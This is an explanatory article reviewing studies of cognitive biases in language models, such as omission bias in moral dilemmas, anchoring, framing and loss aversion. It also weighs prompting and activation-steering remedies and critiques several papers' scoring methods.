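| Instruction | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
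| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step worked best, and stating a principle worked second best. In one dilemma, a doctor discovers that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama-3.1-70B answered directly, it chose not to file a report in one version and not to withdraw a report that was about to be filed in the other. When it reasoned first, it concluded in both versions that the patients needed the medicine, so it chose not to file the report in the first and to withdraw it in the second.

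Omission bias got worse with the two instructions that asked for an answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model tends to choose inaction when it is unsure, then justifies that choice in the rest of its reasoning. This would explain why asking for the opposite argument backfired, though they didn't test the explanation directly.

The prompts that reduced omission bias also increased action bias. Step-by-step thinking lowered omission bias by 16 points on average, but consistent answers rose by only 8 points, and action bias made up the rest. The shift was larger in Gemma-3-27B, whose omission bias fell from 30% to 4% while its action bias rose from 5% to 23%. The omission rate alone therefore overstates the improvement.

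Moral language in the reasoning also doesn't show that a prompt has worked. Lee and colleagues followed 517 cases in which a model had answered no twice when responding directly. With step-by-step thinking, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two yeses. Moral principles, duties or similar ideas appeared in the reasoning in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that changed to two yeses.

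Prompting models to state a principle first raised Llama-3.1-8B's omission bias from 49% to 90%, but reduced the average for the other seven models to about 11%, as low as step-by-step thinking did. The prompt may therefore be a reasonable remedy for models that can follow it.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

An adviser may have good reasons to prefer inaction. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a story and can't check the facts, and some actions can't be undone. Many philosophers also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who holds this view could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to stop a friend from killing it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their omission rate doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

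*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally for caution about removing biases. Because people's mental shortcuts often work well, the paper suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, a preference for inaction could be useful in an adviser with little information, even if it sometimes produces inconsistent answers.

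The paired questions also differ in ways that could matter. In the second version of the deer dilemma, a friend who knows how to euthanise deer has decided to do it, which is some evidence that it is the right choice. In another OMIT pair, someone owes money to a relative who is now much richer. In one version they haven't started to repay it, and in the other they have scheduled a transfer for the next morning, which suggests that they had thought about it and decided to pay. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 never to put a boss or commander in charge of the planned action, because obedience might then lead a model to refuse to interfere. But a friend's judgement or one's own earlier decision can also be a reason not to interfere.

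A model might also have *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are, which isn't quite the same as preferring inaction. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues distinguish it from omission bias and credit Ritov and Baron with separating the two experimentally in 1992. The OMIT test can't separate them because doing nothing always lets an existing plan continue.

The paired design does rule out a preference for one outcome as the explanation. If a chatbot advises against arranging an operation but would let the same operation go ahead once scheduled, its view of the operation's risks and benefits can't explain both answers. Caution might explain them, but a cautious adviser should presumably be more reluctant to act when the action is irreversible or important facts are missing. Researchers could test this by varying those features and checking whether the preference for inaction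 changes. Caution is also a less convincing explanation for the models' near-total preference for inaction on some everyday dilemmas about helping others, where people showed no such preference and little seemed irreversible.

Caution can't justify yes–no bias, because a model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it has advised both staying and leaving. A user can check for this by asking the question both ways in separate chats, so that the first answer can't affect the second.

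## Anchoring, framing and other classic biases

Psychologists discovered most of the famous cognitive biases in ordinary judgements about numbers, risks and money. These biases include anchoring on an irrelevant number, loss aversion and the *framing effect*, in which two descriptions of the same fact lead to different judgements. For example, a supplier that delivers 90% of its orders on time sounds better than one that delivers 10% late.

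### Famous puzzles

Researchers first gave language models the puzzles that psychologists had used on people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. In one, Marcel Binz, who later led the work on Centaur, and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 classic vignettes and found several human-like errors. In the other, published in 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and two co-authors reported that intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

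Such results are hard to interpret because the puzzles are so well known. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Textbooks and websites have repeated the puzzle, the usual mistake and the explanation for decades. A model could therefore make the mistake because it has read that people do, or avoid it because it has read why they shouldn't. Neither answer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. For example, Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed the default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one.

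*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including anchoring and framing. Researchers and psychologists wrote 220 new scenarios by hand, turned them into many different prompts and collected 2.8 million answers. The models answered as the bias predicts in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. New scenarios prevent a model from reciting a stored answer, but it may still recognise the type of puzzle.

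### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues covered more biases by having a model help write the tests. They ranked 188 biases by how many management publications mention them and kept the 30 most discussed that they could test. For each bias they wrote two templates, a control and a treatment, with gaps for details such as the manager's job and the decision to be made. GPT-4o filled the gaps, and the researchers copied shared details from one version into the other so that the two differed in little besides the part meant to induce the bias. They checked 300 of the 30,000 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

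Twenty models from 2024 then took the tests. They could reason before choosing an option, and half the tests listed the options in reverse order. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people do.

The average score was positive for 24 of the 30 biases, though often only slightly. Framing averaged 0.41 and was positive in all 20 models, and anchoring averaged 0.39 and was positive in 19. Loss aversion averaged 0.33 but ranged from about zero in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73 in one of Microsoft's models. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased.

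The models strongly reversed two biases. People tend to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, but the models preferred to sell the losers (−0.69). The models also showed the opposite of status quo bias, favouring the alternative to the option already in place (−0.42). This second result helps interpret the deer dilemma, which couldn't separate status quo bias from omission bias. If chatbots' reluctance to act came from a general attachment to the status quo, we would expect to see it in management decisions too.

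Some of the scores probably don't measure irrationality. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, which means asking for information that couldn't change the decision. In the control, the model states how confident it is about going ahead with a plan, and in the treatment, it states whether it needs more information. A careful manager could be fairly confident in the plan and still want to know more.

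The loss aversion test has a different problem. The model chooses between a certain gain of a and a gamble that wins λa or loses a with equal probability. The gamble's expected value is:

V = ½ × λa − ½ × a = a(λ − 1)/2

Malberg and colleagues require λ to be greater than 2 and describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but that is true only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5 and a is $100, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so a model with no loss aversion should take the certain $100. Even with a larger λ, choosing the certain amount could reflect general risk aversion rather than loss aversion.

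Signed averages, which count the direction of each shift, are a better guide to bias than unsigned ones, because random error inflates the unsigned averages. The models' unsigned averages were between 0.30 and 0.40, while a program that answered at random scored 0.54. The program's answers differed a lot between control and treatment, but in no consistent direction, so its signed average was about zero.

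### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking, which people can sometimes correct by thinking harder. If reasoning has the same effect in AI models, their biases should shrink as they reason more. Kraishan tested this on reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using 30 of Malberg's test pairs, five for each of six biases. Each model answered every question ten times, and the reasoning models did so under several limits on how much they could reason, for a total of 12,350 calls.

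For each pair, Kraishan computed a bias score:

s = k × (treatment average − control average) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. In the example of the marketing manager who is asked about spending more than 87% of a budget, the options run from 0% (option 1) to 100% (option 11). Suppose a model's ten control answers average 6.0 (50%) and its ten treatment answers average 7.6 (66%). The anchor is higher than the average control answer, so k is +1 and the score is (7.6 − 6.0)/10 = 0.16. If the question had mentioned 12% instead, k would be −1, so that a fall counted as anchoring.

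These invented answers give almost exactly the average anchoring score that Kraishan found, 0.163. All seven models showed anchoring, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20.

More reasoning didn't reduce bias. Kraishan measured overall bias by the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction. For GPT-5.1, this was 0.30 with reasoning and 0.24 without. The reasoning version was slightly more biased in all four families, but the average difference of 0.03 could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). Within each model, longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either.

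This second result covers a narrower range of reasoning lengths than the limits suggest, because the limits often had little effect on how much the models reasoned. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit with reasoning on. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,300 and 1,620 and often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude reasoned more when the limit was higher, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest setting. Much longer reasoning might still help.

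The effect of reasoning may depend on the bias. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by having models think step by step. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but had no similar advantage on the other biases.

Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring questions telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by an average of about 1.5 percentage points of the budget, from an effect of 16 points. Even a drop on all five items isn't statistically significant, because if the instruction did nothing, all five would still move in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵), above the usual 5% threshold. Kraishan's main test gave a similar figure (p = 0.057).

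### Are the other biases reversed?

Kraishan's most surprising result is that, of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. The table compares the average scores with those from the original benchmark. The two columns use slightly different formulas, so the signs of the scores are more comparable than their sizes.

| Bias | What differs in the treatment | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, 7 models |
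| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | The question mentions a number | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| Framing | A negative description replaces a positive one | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | The certain gain and the gamble swap places | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | You have already made the decision that the arguments oppose | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | The prompt gives a recent example of the outcome | +0.11 | −0.04 |
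| Escalation of commitment | Someone else made the questionable decision, not you | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Loss aversion had a larger average effect, but results varied so much across its five items that the confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. The effects for confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven models, but not reliably so across items. Kraishan classes availability bias as absent.

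Kraishan suggests that developers' training may have overcorrected the models' biases. Kraishan's models were also newer than Malberg's, and averaging ten answers may have affected the results. A reversal of loss aversion would make some sense, because a model that maximises expected value would choose the gamble whenever it paid more on average, and Ge and colleagues found that several reasoning models do this. But the largest reversal, −0.87, came from the ordinary, non-reasoning version of Qwen3.

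A reversal is much harder to believe for framing. In this test, the model reads a percentage that describes something, then rates that thing on a seven-point scale. A score of −0.34 would mean that models rate a supplier described as having 10% late deliveries about two points *higher* than the same supplier described as having 90% on-time deliveries. A model that had learned to ignore framing would give both descriptions the same rating.

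The scoring might explain this. In its most common form, Malberg and colleagues' score is:

m = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers

The original formula subtracts the treatment from the control, and Kraishan's does the reverse. Suppose a model rates the supplier 6 when the description is positive and 4 when it is negative, as a person might. With k at +1, the original formula gives (6 − 4)/6 = +0.33, and Kraishan's gives (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33. If Kraishan kept the signs of the benchmark's k values, a human-like framing effect would appear reversed, and so would every other human-like bias that the benchmark scores this way.

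A mistake in the signs could produce roughly the pattern in the table, with anchoring positive and the rest negative, because it might not have affected anchoring. The benchmark's general formula measures how far each answer lies from a reference value. If the anchoring tests use the anchor as that value, an answer that moves towards it scores as positive when k is +1. When the anchor is high, moving towards it also raises the answer, which Kraishan's formula scores as positive too.

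No published check confirms this explanation. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean a shift in the human direction, and the code may have adjusted k correctly. The scored data are public, so reading the models' answers to the five framing items could settle the question. Until then, it is safer not to assume that newer models have reversed the human biases. The finding that reasoning didn't help is unaffected, because it depends on the size of the shifts, not their direction.

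It also isn't always clear which direction the bias takes in people. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) describes research on the "Asian disease problem", in which people choose between programmes to fight an outbreak. They tend to choose the safer programme when the options mention lives saved and to gamble when the same options mention deaths. The psychologist David Mandel found that this effect largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers. For example, someone who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 won't see the two descriptions as equivalent. Another study found that people were more cautious in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about bombs. A model tested on suppliers and budgets might therefore differ from people tested on medical programmes even if it responded to framing just as they do.

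### Where the biases come from

A model could pick up a bias in its original training or in later tuning. Early results suggested that tuning affects biases but didn't show whether it strengthens or weakens them. Intuitive errors faded in ChatGPT, which is heavily tuned, but in 2024 Itay Itzhak and three co-authors found that instruction tuning can also introduce biases that the base model lacked, as Kraishan notes.

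They looked at three biases. The first was the *decoy effect*, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A traveller might prefer a cheap, distant hotel to an expensive, central one, but switch to the central hotel after seeing a third that is just as central and costs more. The second was the special appeal of guaranteed outcomes, which Kahneman and Tversky's gambles also showed. The third was *belief bias*, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

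Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show why different chatbots have different biases, because they usually differ in both their original training and their tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes an experiment that separates the two. The researchers took models with different original training and swapped their instruction data, so that each model was tuned on both sets:

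| | Tuned on data set 1 | Tuned on data set 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model A | A1 | A2 |
| Base model B | B1 | B2 |

The researchers compared models that shared their original training with models that shared their tuning data. They also repeated the tuning with different random settings to see how much the biases varied by chance. Models with the same original training had more similar biases, so the differences came mainly from the original training.

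This may be compatible with Cheung and colleagues' finding that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had omission and yes–no biases that its base model lacked. The swap explains differences between models, so it would hardly reveal a bias that both sets of tuning data added to both models. The researchers also swapped instruction data, not the ratings of chatbot answers that Maier holds responsible for those two biases. Original training could therefore account for most differences between models, while later training adds some biases to nearly all of them.

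### Telling a model to avoid bias

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to think carefully. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For the judgement biases, which they took from Malberg's benchmark, they also told the models to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes". They counted an answer as accurate when it matched the model's answer to a control version without the bias-inducing detail. On average, the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

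The average hides large differences between biases. The table shows three that improved and five that got worse.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of control | Overestimate their influence on events | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| In-group bias | Favour members of their own group | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing | Respond to how a fact is described | 17.7% | 24.3% |
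| Negativity bias | Give bad features more weight than good ones | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Halo effect | Let one good or bad quality colour the rest | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Mental accounting | Treat equal sums differently depending on their label | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | Sell winners and keep losers | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Become impatient when a reward is close | 42.8% | 21.8% |

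Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that work well for decisions about money and time. But their measure of accuracy allows a less worrying explanation, at least for hyperbolic discounting. In the control, the model might choose between $100 now and $120 in a month. In the treatment, both rewards come a year later. A biased model takes the $100 in the control but waits for the $120 in the treatment.

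Suppose the instruction makes the model patient enough to wait for the $120 in either case, which would remove the bias. But if the researchers compare its new answer about the distant rewards with its old answer about the near ones, which it gave without the instruction, the answers won't match and the model will be scored as inaccurate. The fall from 42.8% to 21.8% might therefore reflect greater patience rather than greater bias. Giving the instruction with both versions of each question would show which explanation is right.

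The instruction's biggest success is doubtful for a similar reason. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% for random choice. Adding a note that the options were in random order seemed to make their choices depend far less on position, an improvement of 40.5 points. But in the published example, the researchers also shuffled the options when they added the note. The original list of answers about future living standards began with "get better". A model that always chose "get better" would pick the first option every time from that list, but only about a third of the time after shuffling, even if the note had no effect. Shuffling the options without adding the note would have separated the two effects.

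Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases by changing the numbers inside two of the models while they ran. They recorded the models' internal activity on prompts that encouraged a bias and on prompts that discouraged it, and averaged the difference between the two. Then they subtracted a multiple of that difference as the model answered:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the average difference and α sets the strength. Subtracting αv reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting a random direction worked almost as well, with a gap of only 1.6%, so much of the reduction may come from disturbing the model rather than removing anything specific to the bias. At the strength needed for judgement biases, the subtraction also lowered Qwen's performance on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points on average, although Llama's fell by less than one.

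### Is a less biased model a better adviser?

Removing a model's cognitive biases might not improve its decisions. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Vittoria Dentella, Marco Marelli and Luca Rinaldi question two assumptions behind efforts to remove them: that cognitive biases do people no good, and that a model without them would be neutral. They don't question removing social stereotypes, which they note almost everyone supports.

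The paired tests can show that a model is inconsistent, but not how good its decisions are. Suppose the right share of a budget is 40%. One model recommends 45%, but 50% if someone first mentions 87%. Another recommends 90% in both cases. The second model has no anchoring bias but gives much worse advice. Most of Malberg's scenarios have no right answer to compare a model's decisions with.

Dentella and colleagues go further and claim that responding to an "irrelevant" feature can be sensible. Their example is two treatments for a disease, one with a 10% mortality rate and the other with a 90% survival rate. The treatments are equally safe, but most people prefer the one described by its survival rate. A doctor may have chosen that description because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, so a patient who finds it reassuring isn't necessarily making a mistake.

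Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose half of all treatments are better than the alternatives. Doctors speak of survival for 70% of these better treatments and 40% of the rest, and of mortality otherwise. A patient who hears "90% survive" can work out the chance that the treatment is one of the better ones:

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 64%

After hearing "10% die", the chance is only 33%. If the patient repeats the doctor's exact words to a chatbot, the wording is evidence, so the chatbot is right to give slightly different advice in the two cases. A test that expects identical advice would count this difference as bias.

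The argument fails if the wording doesn't reflect the doctor's opinion. A patient may have found the figure on a website or put it in their own words. The wording is then no evidence about the alternatives, and a chatbot that changes its advice because of it is making an error. A chatbot can't always tell where the wording came from, but it can ask how the treatment compares with the alternatives, and the answer would be far more informative than the doctor's choice of words. So the example shows that a framing score of zero isn't always ideal, but it is a weak reason to leave the bias in a model that gives medical advice.

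*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* offers a different defence of anchoring, a mathematical account of how people would estimate numbers if they made the best use of limited time and mental effort. On such an account, a person might start from the number at hand and adjust it until further thought is no longer worth the effort. The estimate would stay a little too close to the anchor, but the time and effort saved would justify the error.

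Anchoring may be reasonable in people because it saves effort, but this defence applies to a language model only if the model is also saving effort. If it is, we would expect it to anchor less when it reasons for longer. Kraishan's models still anchored at the greatest amount of reasoning they used. This isn't decisive, since the extra reasoning may have gone into something other than adjusting the estimate, but it doesn't support the idea that models anchor to save effort.

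Dentella and colleagues are more convincing on whether correcting a bias is neutral. They describe a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could swerve and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would carry on, but programming it to swerve means deciding that saving more lives justifies steering into someone. Developers face a similar choice with a chatbot that recommends an operation when it reads about survival and advises against it when it reads about mortality. They can make the chatbot consistent by having it recommend the operation both times or neither time. The bias score would be zero either way, so they need some other reason to prefer one answer, such as medical evidence or the patient's priorities.
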